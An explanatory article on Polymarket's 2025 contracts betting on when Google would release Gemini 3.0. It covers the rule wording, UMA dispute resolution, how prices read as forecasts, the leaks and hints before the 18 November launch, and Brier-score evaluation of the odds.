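# Polymarket contracts on Google's Gemini releases in 2025

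## What the contracts said and how they were settled

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events by trading shares in possible outcomes. It runs on a blockchain, takes bets in dollars or cryptocurrency and had a valuation of $15 billion by the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini is Google's family of AI models. During 2025, traders on Polymarket bet on when Google would release the next generation, which they called Gemini 3.0. The two main sets of contracts drew about $30 million in volume, the total value of all trades. That is much more than traders had at risk at any one time.

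### Prices, deadlines and exact days

A contract on Polymarket is a yes-or-no question with two kinds of share, Yes and No. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) explains that a trader can always swap one unit of a dollar-pegged digital currency for one share of each kind. At the end, the winning share pays $1 and the losing share pays nothing. If Yes costs 69 cents, a buyer will either gain 31 cents or lose 69, and will break even on average if the chance of Yes is 69%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell, so people read the price as a probability.

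Reading a contract's price as a probability is only approximate, because it ignores traders' appetite for risk and the cost of tying up money. Struct, a site that archives Polymarket trades, lists the last sales in the Gemini 3.0 contract with a 30 November deadline. Holders sold Yes shares at 99.9 cents. One holder gave up about $2.30 on some 2,300 shares, presumably to get the cash immediately.

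The Gemini 3.0 bets came in two types. A deadline contract paid if Google released the model by a stated date. Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?*, a listing on a trading site, counts eight of these with $16.4 million in volume, and the deadlines in Struct's archive run from 31 August to 31 December 2025. An exact-day contract paid only if the release fell on one particular day. Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?* has 18 of them, one for each day from 13 to 29 November and one for "November 30 2025 or later", with $13.5 million in volume. The contract for 18 November, the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, took $9.3 million of that. (The totals are rough. Struct's rounded figures for just five of the eight deadline contracts already add up to about $17 million.)

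Several deadline contracts can pay on the same release, since a model that is out by 22 November is also out by 30 November, but only one exact-day contract can pay. The 18 exact-day prices should therefore add up to roughly $1, while the eight deadline prices need not add up to any particular total. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest (2025)* describes the constraint that exactly one outcome ends up true in a market with several. This constraint failed for the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, because Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won and the system allowed only one winner.

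Fan and colleagues call a set of deadlines for one event a "deadline ladder". Subtracting each deadline's price from the next one's gives a forecast of when the event will happen. The prices below are invented.

| Deadline | Price of Yes (invented) | Chance of release since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October | 20 cents | 20% |
| 15 November | 35 cents | 15% |
| 30 November | 65 cents | 30% |
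| 31 December | 90 cents | 25% |

The 65-cent price for a release by 30 November includes the chance of a release by 15 November, which traders price at 35 cents. The prices imply a 30% chance of a release in the second half of November and a 10% chance of no release in 2025. A trader can bet on the second half of November by buying Yes on 30 November and No on 15 November for 65 cents each. The pair pays $2 if the release falls between the two dates and $1 otherwise, so the trader risks 30 cents for a chance at an extra dollar.

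The price of a contract for a single deadline can mislead. Fan and colleagues found that a week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for a strike by 28 February stood at 20 cents and the one for a strike by 31 December at 75. Traders expected a strike, but later. Similarly, the price of a Gemini contract with a near deadline could be low even when traders were almost certain that the model would eventually be released.

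### The Gemini 3.0 rule

Both sets of contracts used the same rule text. *Resolution*, Polymarket's guide for traders, states that a contract's title only describes the question and that the rules decide the answer. Almost any imprecise word in the rules could therefore lead to a dispute, which holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA may end up settling by vote.

The rule's main requirement was that Google make the model available to the general public. An open beta or a waiting list with open signups counted, but a closed beta or any other private access did not. AI companies often release a model as a "preview" and drop the label months later. A preview that anybody can open is in effect an open beta, so there was little basis for arguing that it was unfinished and therefore unreleased. A model for paying subscribers only, or one that Google switched on for a small share of users at a time,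 would have been harder to judge, and the rule did not address either case. Because a waiting list counted, a contract could also have resolved Yes when hardly anyone had used the model.

The model also had to be a product "explicitly named Gemini 3.0", with "Gemini 3.0 pro" as an example, or one "recognized as a successor to Gemini 2.0". Google called its model Gemini 3 Pro, without the ".0". Read literally, that name did not meet the first condition, but the model met the second, though the text did not specify who had to recognize it as a successor. Past votes also supported counting it. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an unofficial digest of UMA decisions, voters put clear intent above technicalities, and they treated MicroStrategy as the same entity after it renamed itself Strategy.

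The rule excluded "Gemini 2.5 or similar". Gemini 2.5 was also a successor to 2.0, so without the exclusion, holders of Yes shares could have claimed a win on a model already in use. "Or similar" was vaguer, but it would presumably have covered a Gemini 2.7 if Google had made one.

Google also had to announce the release publicly. Users sometimes spot a new model in a company's products before the company mentions it, and under this rule such a sighting was not enough. The rule did not make clear how an exact-day contract would settle if everyone could use the model on Monday and Google announced it on Tuesday. Its opening sentence tied the outcome to the date of public availability, which favours Monday, but a later sentence made the announcement part of what counted as a release, which favours Tuesday.

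Precedents differ on whether an event counts if it happens before the deadline but is confirmed afterwards. Polymarket Guide reports that in contracts on large earthquakes, the quake must happen before the deadline but the official record of it may appear later. In 2026, Strategy sold bitcoin before the deadline of a contract on whether it would do so, but disclosed the sale afterwards. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that the vote upheld "No". One trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 argued that the voters had no choice, because they must follow the rules as Polymarket writes them.

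The contracts used Eastern Time for their dates, so a release at 9:30 pm in California, where Google has its headquarters, would have counted as the next day. A midnight cutoff had also mattered in November 2025, when traders bet on the day the US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill two and a half hours before midnight on 12 November, but the official website still showed the government as closed. The Defiant's *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* reports that the odds on 12 November fell from a peak of 97% to 72% by 11 pm and to 1% at midnight.

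The contracts named official information from Google as the "primary" source and a consensus of credible reporting as additional verification. Apart from the word "primary", they did not specify which source would prevail if reporters were using the model but Google had said nothing. UMA voters have applied such clauses inconsistently. Polymarket Guide describes how voters insisted on official confirmation for a motor race in Detroit, although the rule allowed press consensus, but accepted press consensus for New York's Democratic mayoral primary.

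### Proposal, dispute and vote

A contract settles only after someone proposes an outcome through the UMA system and puts down a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to challenge the proposal. If nobody does, the contract pays out, and the proposer gets back the bond plus a reward, usually $5 according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. Risking $750 for $5 makes sense only for someone who is right more than 99% of the time, or who holds winning shares and wants the payout.

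A challenger posts a bond of the same size. The first challenge leads to a second proposal, and only a second challenge sends the question to a vote of UMA token holders. A disputed contract takes four to six days to settle, including one or two days of debate and about two of voting. The voters can choose Yes, No, "too early" or, rarely, "unknown", in which case every share pays 50 cents. The winner takes half of the loser's bond. Polymarket may also clarify a rule during trading, as long as it doesn't change the basic intent of the question.

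Polymarket's description of proposing as open to anyone needs qualifying for the second half of 2025. In July, UMA put forward a "managed" version of its system. According to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket's Response*, one aim was to give Polymarket more direct control over how contracts settle. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited related code, describes the new version as the old propose-and-dispute model with added administrative controls.

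In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) counted 558 disputed contracts among the 140,582 that Polymarket had listed by 27 October 2025, or only 0.4%. They also gave language models the rule texts and had them predict which contracts would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that wording matters little and that messy events cause most disputes. That inference is a bit hasty, since a model can miss a bad clause that traders later find. Still, it fits with the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, 54% of which ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an outcome before the contract could be settled.

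The notorious disputes are of other kinds. Traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025, then disagreed about whether a dark jacket with roughly matching trousers counted. UMA's voters decided on No. In March 2025, the voters accepted a Yes on a US–Ukraine mineral deal, although Liu and colleagues note that nobody had yet reached a qualifying agreement. They treat the mineral contract as a security failure because the vote contradicted a publicly known answer. The suit contract had no single correct answer, a problem that honest voting cannot fix.

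No documented dispute over a 2025 Gemini contract is known. A minor one could have gone unnoticed, because there is no vote if the first proposed outcome is challenged but the second is accepted, and uncontroversial votes seldom make the news.

### Polymarket's bet on its own launch

The closest parallel to a disputed model release was a contract on whether Polymarket's own US platform would go live in 2025. Trading began in late July, just after Polymarket announced the purchase of a regulated US exchange. The contract would resolve Yes only if a real-money trade was "publicly placed" on that exchange by 31 December, according to the rule reproduced in Accrue's *Will Polymarket US go live in 2025?*

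In November the company let in a small group of users, who placed real bets. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, told a conference that the exchange was "actually live and operational" and immediately afterwards that it was "effectively in a beta test", according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Testing US Prediction Market in Move to Reopening* (2025). Holders of either Yes or No shares could cite these remarks in their favor.

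The question went to a UMA vote in early December. Bloomberg's *Polymarket is struggling with a $59 million bet about itself* (2025) reports that more than 90% of the voting tokens backed Yes, while a website for the US venue still described the company as "working hard to get the US platform ready for launch". Volume rose roughly 90% in a day as traders bought in before the decision. The largest holder of No shares faced a loss of more than $23,000. Polymarket could have clarified the rule but chose not to, although the contract was about its own conduct.

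The outcome depended on the meaning of "publicly", which the rule did not define. The Gemini rule excluded closed betas, so a Google test with invited developers could not have caused the same dispute, though a gradual rollout to ordinary users might have.

### The wording of 2026

Polymarket's later Gemini rules are longer. The rule for Gemini 3.2 counts the Pro, Deep Think, Flash and Flash-lite variants. It excludes models for video, images, music and robotics, even if they carry the 3.2 number. If Google moves an existing preview to "general availability", the finished-product stage, that does not count as a new release. Struct reproduces the rule for a deadline contract, and Orrery's *Will Gemini 3.2 be released on May 22?* reproduces it for an exact-day contract.

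The biggest change is that Google no longer has to announce a model for it to qualify, as the 2025 rule required. A model now also qualifies if the public can use it and Google's website explicitly labels it. Placeholder text and labelling errors do not count unless they correspond to a usable model. Polymarket did not apply the change everywhere. The Gemini 3.5 rule on Accrue still requires an announcement, and adds that further Gemini 3 models will not count.

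The longer rules still left some cases unclear. The 3.2 rule accepts "Gemini 3.2/3.3/3.4, etc." and rejects a new flagship generation such as Gemini 4, but it is unclear whether "etc." would have covered a jump from 3.1 straight to 3.5.

### Scoring the odds

Once a contract has settled, the Brier score measures how good its price was as a forecast. The score is the squared difference between the probability implied by the price and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). If Yes was priced at 69 cents, the score is (0.69 − 1)² = 0.096 if the release came in time and 0.69² = 0.476 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The score for a group of contracts is the average of their individual scores.

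That average is unreliable for Gemini because one release date settles every contract. If the release in the invented ladder came on 18 November, the four contracts would score 0.04, 0.1225, 0.1225 and 0.01, an average of 0.074. If it came on 2 December, only the 30 November contract's score would change, rising to 0.4225 and doubling the average to 0.149. The traders' forecast is the same in both cases, but a two-week delay by Google turns a good record into a mediocre one. Listing more deadlines would add scores but no more releases to test the forecasts against.

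The exact-day contracts exaggerate the market's skill even more. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the 18 outcomes the same probability, about 5.6%, would have averaged 0.052, because 17 of the 18 answers were bound to be No. The same problem affects Fan and colleagues' data on geopolitical bets. They tested warnings that an event would happen within seven days, which it did 3.9% of the time. Single contracts scored 0.062 and whole ladders 0.033. A constant forecast of 3.9% would have scored 0.038, better than the single contracts and only slightly worse than the ladders.

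## March to October 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first Gemini 3 deadlines

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, with "Experimental" in its name. Developers could try it for free immediately, but the Gemini app at first offered it only to paying subscribers. Google opened it to all app users before the end of the month, according to its *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025). The model then spent months as a "preview". *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains* describes an improved version that topped two public rankings but was still labelled a preview. Google declared the model generally available on 17 June, twelve weeks after the announcement.

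Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)*, an entry in a research group's database of AI models, puts the release at 31 March, six days after the announcement, and gives no reason for the difference. A deadline contract could have gone either way, depending on which event its rule treated as the release:

| Event treated as the release | Date | Deadline 28 March | Deadline 31 March | Deadline 31 May |
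|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, with free access for developers | 25 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI's release date | 31 March | No | Yes | Yes |
| General availability | 17 June | No | No | No |

With exact-day contracts, each row would have produced a different winner. Polymarket's later rule for Gemini 3.0 counted open betas, so it would probably have pointed to 25 March. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists free access to the experimental model through Google's developer site, with limits on use. Those limits probably wouldn't have mattered, because the rule set no minimum for how much people must be able to use a model. Epoch's date would have carried little weight, since the rule made Google's information the primary source.

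### The March contract on the best model

No Polymarket contract on the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro is known. The closest is one on whether Google would have the top AI model on 31 March, for which Struct lists $936,000 in volume and 2,210 traders. It paid if a Google model had the highest score on Chatbot Arena at noon Eastern Time that day. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Alphabetical order broke ties, so Google would have won a tie with xAI, the maker of Grok.

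Google took the lead on Chatbot Arena only with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 26 March, *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump* (Sharma, 2025) reported that the model stood 40 points above its closest competitors, Grok-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, after the largest jump in the leaderboard's history. Anyone who bought Yes in mid-March was therefore betting largely on timing, because a release of the same model on 2 April would have been too late.

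A 40-point lead on the Arena's scale means that voters prefer the leader's answer only about 56% of the time. A rival could still have caught up in the remaining five days, and OpenAI did release a new version of GPT-4o, with 26 March in its name, but it scored 1,406 points to Gemini's 1,437 in DeepLearning.AI's article. In the contract's closing trades, Yes shares sold for 99.8 and 99.9 cents. Those trades came too late to show how far Gemini's release had moved the odds.

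Before Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model collected votes on the Arena under the codename "nebula". In the autumn, traders therefore had reason to think that a strong Arena model with an unfamiliar name might be Google's next one.

### Four deadlines without a release

The first four Gemini 3.0 deadlines all passed without a release, and the contracts resolved No. Struct has records for 31 August, 30 September, 15 October and 31 October:

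| Deadline | Volume | Traders | Price of Yes in the last trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | $200,000 | 444 | 0.1 to 0.6 cents |
| 30 September | $121,000 | 408 | 0.1 to 0.7 cents |
| 15 October | $879,000 | 1,740 | 0.1 to 0.2 cents |
| 31 October | $4 million | 4,289 | 0.1 cents |

Together they drew about $5.2 million, most of it on the two October deadlines. That was a little under a third of the $16.4 million that Accrue gives for all eight deadlines. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives volumes for Polymarket's monthly contracts on which company had the best model: $7.5 million in August 2025, $2.9 million in September and $4.7 million in October. The August best-model contracts drew 37 times as much as the 31 August deadline. The two October deadlines together drew slightly more than the October best-model contracts, though some of the trading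 on those deadlines may date from earlier months.

A contract could reach a high volume without traders expecting a release. Every trade has two sides, and many of the late ones involved no real disagreement. Near the end of the 31 October contract, an account called "tourists" bought about 21,400 No shares at 99.9 cents each, paying some $21,400 for a profit of $21. Trades like this add thousands of dollars to the volume but provide almost no information about when Google would release a model.

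Somebody paid $4 for 2,000 Yes shares in the 15 October contract, at 0.2 cents each. The buyer's account name ends in a computer timestamp for 5:11 am Eastern Time on 15 October, apparently when the account was opened, so the purchase came on the contract's last day or just after it. The buyer would have collected $2,000 if Google had released the model by midnight.

The Brier score of that price is 0.002², or 0.000004, and the highest price in the table, 0.7 cents, scores 0.00005. These scores would be excellent for forecasts made a month ahead, but they required no skill with only hours left and no word from Google.

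### What the leaks told traders

People betting on AI already routinely looked for clues. In August 2025, *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) described enthusiasts searching social media, ranking sites and obscure parts of the internet, and put trading across AI prediction markets at around $20 million that month. Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, noticed that other people were misreading a ranking site in favour of OpenAI's new GPT-5. McCoy bet $4,500 that Google's Gemini would be the month's best AI and made $10,000 within hours.

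McCoy's method suited a contract on a ranking, because the ranking decided the outcome and anyone could look it up. Traders in the Gemini 3.0 contracts had nothing comparable. A leak could show that Google had a new model but give very little indication of the day Google would release it.

In early November, a user of Google's developer forum wrote in *WHEN WILL Gemini 3.0 FINALLY BE RELEASED TO US ?!* (Cdkk_Wmfg, 2025) that they had followed the model since August, when the chief executive of Flowith, an AI start-up, was posting about it. Posts by an outsider were weak evidence. They made it more likely that Google was developing Gemini 3.0, which few people can have doubted, but gave no reason to expect a release by 31 August. The small sums in the August contract suggest that few traders took that deadline seriously.

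There was better evidence in September. According to Cdkk_Wmfg, Google had begun A/B tests, showing some users a new version of a product and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Unreleased models also appeared on the Arena, as "nebula" had in the spring. If these were versions of Gemini 3.0, Google had a working model that it was willing to let the public try.

None of this counted as a release under the contract's rule, and the tests did not reveal a launch date. Google might have been days from a launch, or still comparing several candidates and planning to train the best one further. The release came on 18 November, at least seven weeks after the September tests. A trader who correctly identified the model in September, bought Yes for 30 September or 15 October, and held the position until the contract resolved would have lost the whole stake.

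Cdkk_Wmfg also wrote that in early November the model was in "dogfooding", when a company's own staff use a product before customers do. Staff testing usually comes before public testing, so the user may have been guessing. If the description was right, Google was still testing the model internally after the 31 October deadline.

### The October rumour

In October, traders had a rumoured release window for the first time, from the 22nd to the 31st. This was too late for the 15 October contract but within the deadline of the 31 October one. The later contract drew more than four times as much volume as the earlier one. The rumour may explain part of that gap, although the later contract was also open for longer.

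Powerdrill, a company that sells forecasting software, repeated the rumour in a blog post to dismiss it. It attributed the rumour to "insider claims", screenshots and leaked benchmark results, but identified nobody in a position to know. A trader therefore couldn't tell whether many people had independent information or were all repeating one guess. Even if the rumour had come from a genuine leak of Google's plan, Google could still have delayed the release.

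Powerdrill's own forecast gave a December release a 40% chance, mainly because Google had released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. Two releases are thin evidence of a pattern. Powerdrill also rated Google's readiness at 9 out of 10, partly on the frequency of changes to its code, without explaining how an outsider could measure that. The rating seems to add nothing to the forecast. Powerdrill was right to distrust the rumour, though. Google released the model in November, so the 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a coin flip.

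### Pichai's statement

On 29 October, two days before the deadline, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on an earnings call that Gemini 3 would come out in 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 set for 2025 launch as Google CEO Pichai manages expectations* reports that he also spoke of taking time over a "notably improved model" and said, "So I think that may take slightly longer."

Pichai's statement was far better evidence than any leak, because he knew the plans, was speaking on the record, and had good reason not to mislead shareholders. It strongly supported Yes on the contract with a 31 December deadline. The only remaining risks were a delay of more than two months or a change of plan.

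Pichai's statement was much less informative about the nearer deadlines. Everything he said was consistent with a release on 30 October, but a chief executive planning to launch in the next day or two would probably have chosen different words, so the statement counted somewhat against the 31 October contract. He used "slightly longer" to describe how long it takes to improve on models that are already good, and he named no month, so the phrase is not good evidence of a December release.

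The Decoder points out that Google had usually released new Gemini versions in December. It did so with 1.0 and 2.0, but it released 2.5 Pro in March, so traders had reason not to rely too heavily on that pattern. Google also didn't need a new model to lead the Arena, though it may have had other reasons to hurry. DeFi Rate's figures show Gemini 2.5 Pro winning the monthly contracts on the top model in August, September and October at Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival.

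### Did traders expect the model too early?

The people who spread the October rumour were wrong. Whether Polymarket's traders as a group were also wrong depends on what they paid for Yes in the 31 October contract well before the deadline. A price of 60 cents on 20 October would look like a serious mistake, with a Brier score of 0.36, while 20 cents would score 0.04 and look sensible. The $4 million in volume and the closing trades at 0.1 cents are compatible with either price.

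The four missed deadlines don't settle whether traders reasoned well, because all four outcomes depended on the same release date. A trader who gave an October release a 25% chance might have had good reasons for that estimate, even though no release came that month.

On Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, *On what DAY will Gemini 3 be released?* (Bayesian, 2025) asked traders to pick the day, starting with 22 October. Its definition of a release was looser than Polymarket's, because the model only had to be available to some members of the public and Google didn't have to announce it.

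A trading bot on the site noted that each of the six days from 24 to 29 October stood at about 8%, and concluded that Bayesian expected a release in that window. That would make the odds of a release in those six days nearly even. But the figures look like the equal starting prices of a new question and shouldn't be scored as a forecast, because the two weekend days had the same 8% as the others even though a weekend launch was very unlikely.

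Bayesian replied that the bot's reasoning "made sense like a week ago but no longer", so at least one active trader had found a late-October release plausible. Bayesian then recommended buying whichever Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday was cheapest, up to about 15 December, and paying no more than about 6 cents. There were 18 such days from 4 November to 15 December. Spreading the chances evenly over them gives each day 5.6%, close to Bayesian's limit, and implies a two-thirds chance of a release by the end of November. That forecast scores 0.11 for the end-of-November deadline.

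Manifold's prices from about 3 November fit this more patient view. The price for every October day had fallen to 0.1%. The prices for 3 to 10 November added up to about 12%, nearly all of it on 4 to 6 November. Gemini 3 was not released in those eight days, so the 12% forecast scores 0.015. In early November, the play-money traders, at least, were not expecting Gemini 3 too early.

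## November 2025: the release of Gemini 3 Pro

The 15 November deadline passed without a release, like the four before it. Its contract was the largest so far to resolve No. Struct records about $5 million in volume from 3,810 traders, with Yes shares at 0.3 cents or less in the last trades. The 15th was a Saturday, so anyone still holding Yes on Friday evening needed Google to launch a flagship model at the weekend.

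Traders had not given up on November, though. The days before the deadline had brought the best evidence yet that a launch was close.

### The sightings of 12 and 13 November

On 12 November TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features in AI products, reported that the newest version of Gemini's iPhone app contained the line "Try 3 Pro to create images with the newer version of Nano Banana". Nano Banana is Google's image generator. TestingCatalog took the line for an advertisement that would appear on launch day. It also found Gemini 3 Pro in a menu of models for business customers. Codenames on the Arena had shown only that Google was testing something. Advertising copy is better evidence about timing, because a company has little use for it until it is nearly ready to launch.

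A day later, users began reporting that Canvas, a Gemini feature for making web pages and drawings, had become much better on phones than on the web. Android Sage, in *Possible Gemini 3 Rollout* (2025), compared web pages made from the same prompt on both and found the phone version clearly better. The app still labelled the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Android Sage concluded that Gemini 3.0 had arrived and that Google was hiding it under the old name.

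The Canvas evidence was weak because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one pair of web pages proves little. Users also suspected that only some prompts reached the new model, and that asking for a revision might send the conversation back to Gemini 2.5. No drawing could disprove this theory, since users could attribute good ones to Gemini 3 and bad ones to Gemini 2.5. TestingCatalog considered whether an improved Gemini 2.5 explained the results, but thought Gemini 3 more likely because of the timing.

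Even if the users were right, an unannounced model could not count under Polymarket's rule. Manifold's looser rule probably excluded it too, because Bayesian required the model to be on an official Google website or the developer interface, and the improvement appeared only in the phone apps.

TestingCatalog correctly expected a wider release "as soon as next week". Forecasters on Metaculus, a site where people predict events without betting money, were slightly more cautious. Around 15 November, the combined estimate of 29 forecasters on mrbenmoore's question *When will Google first release Gemini 3.0?* (2025) was 22 November.

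In the forum thread that Cdkk_Wmfg had started, a user noticed that Google's public release notes listed models it would deprecate, or begin to retire, on 18 November. The user admitted that this was "Not the same as a release date", and it was thin evidence, since companies retire old models for many reasons. But it gave outsiders some reason to favour the 18th as the release date. That day was also a Tuesday, as were 25 March, when Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 17 June, when it declared that model generally available.

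Traders could use such clues to bet on Polymarket's exact-day contracts. These probably opened around 12 or 13 November, since the earliest day offered was the 13th and that day's contract drew only $20,000.

### Pichai's two emojis

By the early hours of Monday 17 November, Sundar Pichai had replied with two "thinking" emojis to an X post showing a price of 69% on Polymarket's contract for a release by 22 November. With the 15th already past, that price meant a 69% chance of a launch within essentially one working week. *Google Gemini 3 Dropping This Month?* (Malik, 2025) described the 69% as the chance of a release on 22 November itself, which cannot be right, because the 22nd was a Saturday and the contract for that exact day seems to have traded at about a cent.

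The price then rose to 88%, according to a news aggregator, which also reported a price of 77% for a release on Tuesday the 18th. No known dated Polymarket record confirms either figure.

A probability of 69% is odds of 0.69 to 0.31, or about 2.2 to 1, and a probability of 88% is odds of about 7.3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the release is coming by the deadline than if it isn't. Here it is 7.3 divided by 2.2, or about 3.3. A trader who thought there was a 30% chance of such a reply from Pichai just before a launch would have had to put the chance at about 9% otherwise.

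The ratio of 3.3 covers everything that traders learned between the two prices, however, not only the emojis. Malik's article also mentioned the sightings in Canvas and the phone app, and Business Insider had run the headline "Google's Gemini 3 is imminent" on 15 November. A single large buyer can also push up a price without any news. If the other news was twice as likely when a launch was near as when it was not, the emojis would account for a ratio of only 1.65, and on their own they would have raised the price from 69% to about 79%.

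The joking reply from Pichai, Google's chief executive, was evidence for an early launch. He knew the launch plan and was more likely to make the joke if the release was close. If Google had been aiming for December, drawing attention to a 69% chance of a release that week would have set his followers up for a disappointment, and he had been careful to lower expectations on the October earnings call.

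Pichai's emojis were only weak evidence of an imminent launch. A thinking face can express doubt about the odds as easily as amusement. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) described weeks of "vague posting, and wink emojis" before the launch, and a trader who had bought Yes for the nearest deadline after each hint would mostly have lost money. Google was also adding Polymarket's odds to its own products at the time, so Pichai had a reason to play along with a post about Polymarket whatever the launch date, which pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. A ratio of 3.3 looks too high for the emojis alone.

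Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, went further than the traders, writing that the post signalled a launch "just days away". Investors in Google's parent company, Alphabet, were calmer. Malik reports that sentiment about the stock on Stocktwits, a social network for small investors, was "neutral" early on Monday. A few days' difference in the launch date matters very little to a shareholder, but it decided whether a Polymarket trader got $1 or nothing.

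### How sure were traders of Tuesday?

The contract for 18 November drew more than two-thirds of all trading in the exact-day contracts, and no other day reached $500,000. All exact-day volumes here are Accrue's, and other archives count differently. For 17 November, Struct has $497,000 where Accrue has $444,000, but for 28 November Struct has only $61,000 against Accrue's $238,000. Struct's figures can be higher or lower than Accrue's, so there is no simple way to convert between them.

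Trading volume is a poor guide to what traders believed. Saturday the 22nd drew more trading than the preceding Thursday or Friday, although hardly anyone can have expected a weekend launch. Prices would be more useful, and for nearly every contract Accrue records the last price change before the contract settled at $1 or $0. The 18 November contract rose by 35.4 cents, which implies an earlier price of 64.6 cents.

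| Release day | Volume | Last recorded change | Implied earlier price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $9.3 million | +35.4 cents | 64.6 cents |
| 19 November | $475,000 | −15.8 cents | 15.8 cents |
| 20 November | $300,000 | −8.1 cents | 8.1 cents |
| 21 November | $314,000 | −2.1 cents | 2.1 cents |
| 22 November | $415,000 | −0.9 cents | 0.9 cents |
| 23 to 29 November (seven contracts) | $1.5 million | −5.3 cents in total | 5.3 cents in total |
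| 30 November or later | $381,000 | −5.8 cents | 5.8 cents |

Accrue doesn't state how long before settlement the earlier price applied, so 64.6 cents may not have been the price on the day before the launch. The interval may have been about 24 hours. Orrery's *The market moved* labels the last change in the 31 December deadline contract, a rise of 1.4 cents to $1, as a 24-hour change, and Accrue may be using the same data. The contracts for 14, 15, 16 and 17 November also fit this interval, since each ended with a fall of between 0.5 and 0.9 cents, which is plausible for a day that was running out. If all the changes had been measured from Monday the 17th, the contracts for the 14th to the 16th would have had almost no value left to lose.

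The prices in the table also add up to $1.03, close to the $1 expected if exact-day prices were all recorded at the same moment. The 64.6 cents was therefore probably a genuine price from Monday or early Tuesday, although the hour is unknown.

The same prices give some support to the aggregator's 88%. The contracts for 18 to 22 November add up to 91.5 cents of the $1.03, which is an 89% chance of a release by the 22nd. The prices do not support the 77% for Tuesday, which may be from another hour, perhaps after the leak on Tuesday morning, or may be wrong.

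### The leaked model card and the launch

On the morning of 18 November, before announcing Gemini 3 Pro, Google posted its model card, a document that describes the model and gives its test results, on its website and then took it down. An X user called cheaty had already posted a screenshot, the link and an archived copy, according to BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch*. One mirror of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the time as 13:16 in central Europe, or 7:16 am Eastern Time. Goldman's report of the launch appeared at 11:00 am, so traders who saw the card early had over three hours to act on it.

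The card did not give a release date, as BGR points out, but it did contain strong hints. In *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, the user denysvitali noticed that the file's title included "November 18, 2025 - v2" and took this as further confirmation of a release that day. The card compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was less than a week old, so Google must have finished the document very recently. It also mentioned a product called Google Antigravity, which nobody in the discussion could identify and whose documentation address still led to Google's home page.

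The leaked card was much stronger evidence than the emojis, because Google had little reason to put a finished card on its servers weeks before a launch. If a leak like this was 50 times likelier on launch day than on another day (an invented but plausible figure), it would have justified raising the price from 64.6 cents to about 99. Anyone who could still buy at 64.6 cents stood to gain 55% by the afternoon. The main risks were that the date in the title referred only to the document, or that Google would postpone the launch because of the leak. Both risks were small, and the contract had almost 17 hours left to run.

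Google announced the model later that morning in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), and the launch clearly met the contract's conditions. Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* states that Gemini 3 Pro was "rolling out globally", which could have complicated the contract's resolution if some users had had to wait until Wednesday. But Google Cloud's technical documentation page, *Gemini 3 Pro*, lists a public preview with a release date of 18 November, so access didn't depend on the speed of the app's rollout. Android Authority reported that Google held back Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, for safety testers. If Google had launched only that mode, the contracts would have stayed open, because testers' access is private.

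The 18 November contract paid out, as did the deadline contracts for 22 November, 30 November and 31 December. Struct puts the 30 November contract's volume at $6 million. In its closing trades, an account called "ganatalak" sold about 5,200 No shares for roughly $5 in total. The shares would have been worth about $5,200 if Google had waited until December.

### Scoring the November prices

Few of the November prices have a date attached, and the ones that do are mostly from the last days before the launch.

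| Date of forecast | Forecast | Probability | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 November | Release by 22 November, derived from Bayesian's advice | 50% | 0.25 |
| By early 17 November | Release by 22 November, Polymarket price in Malik | 69% | 0.096 |
| Probably 17 or 18 November | Release on 18 November, inferred from Accrue | 64.6% | 0.125 |
| Probably 17 or 18 November | Release by 31 December, inferred from Orrery | 98.6% | 0.0002 |
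| Unknown | Release by 22 November, unconfirmed | 88% | 0.014 |
| Unknown | Release on 18 November, unconfirmed | 77% | 0.053 |

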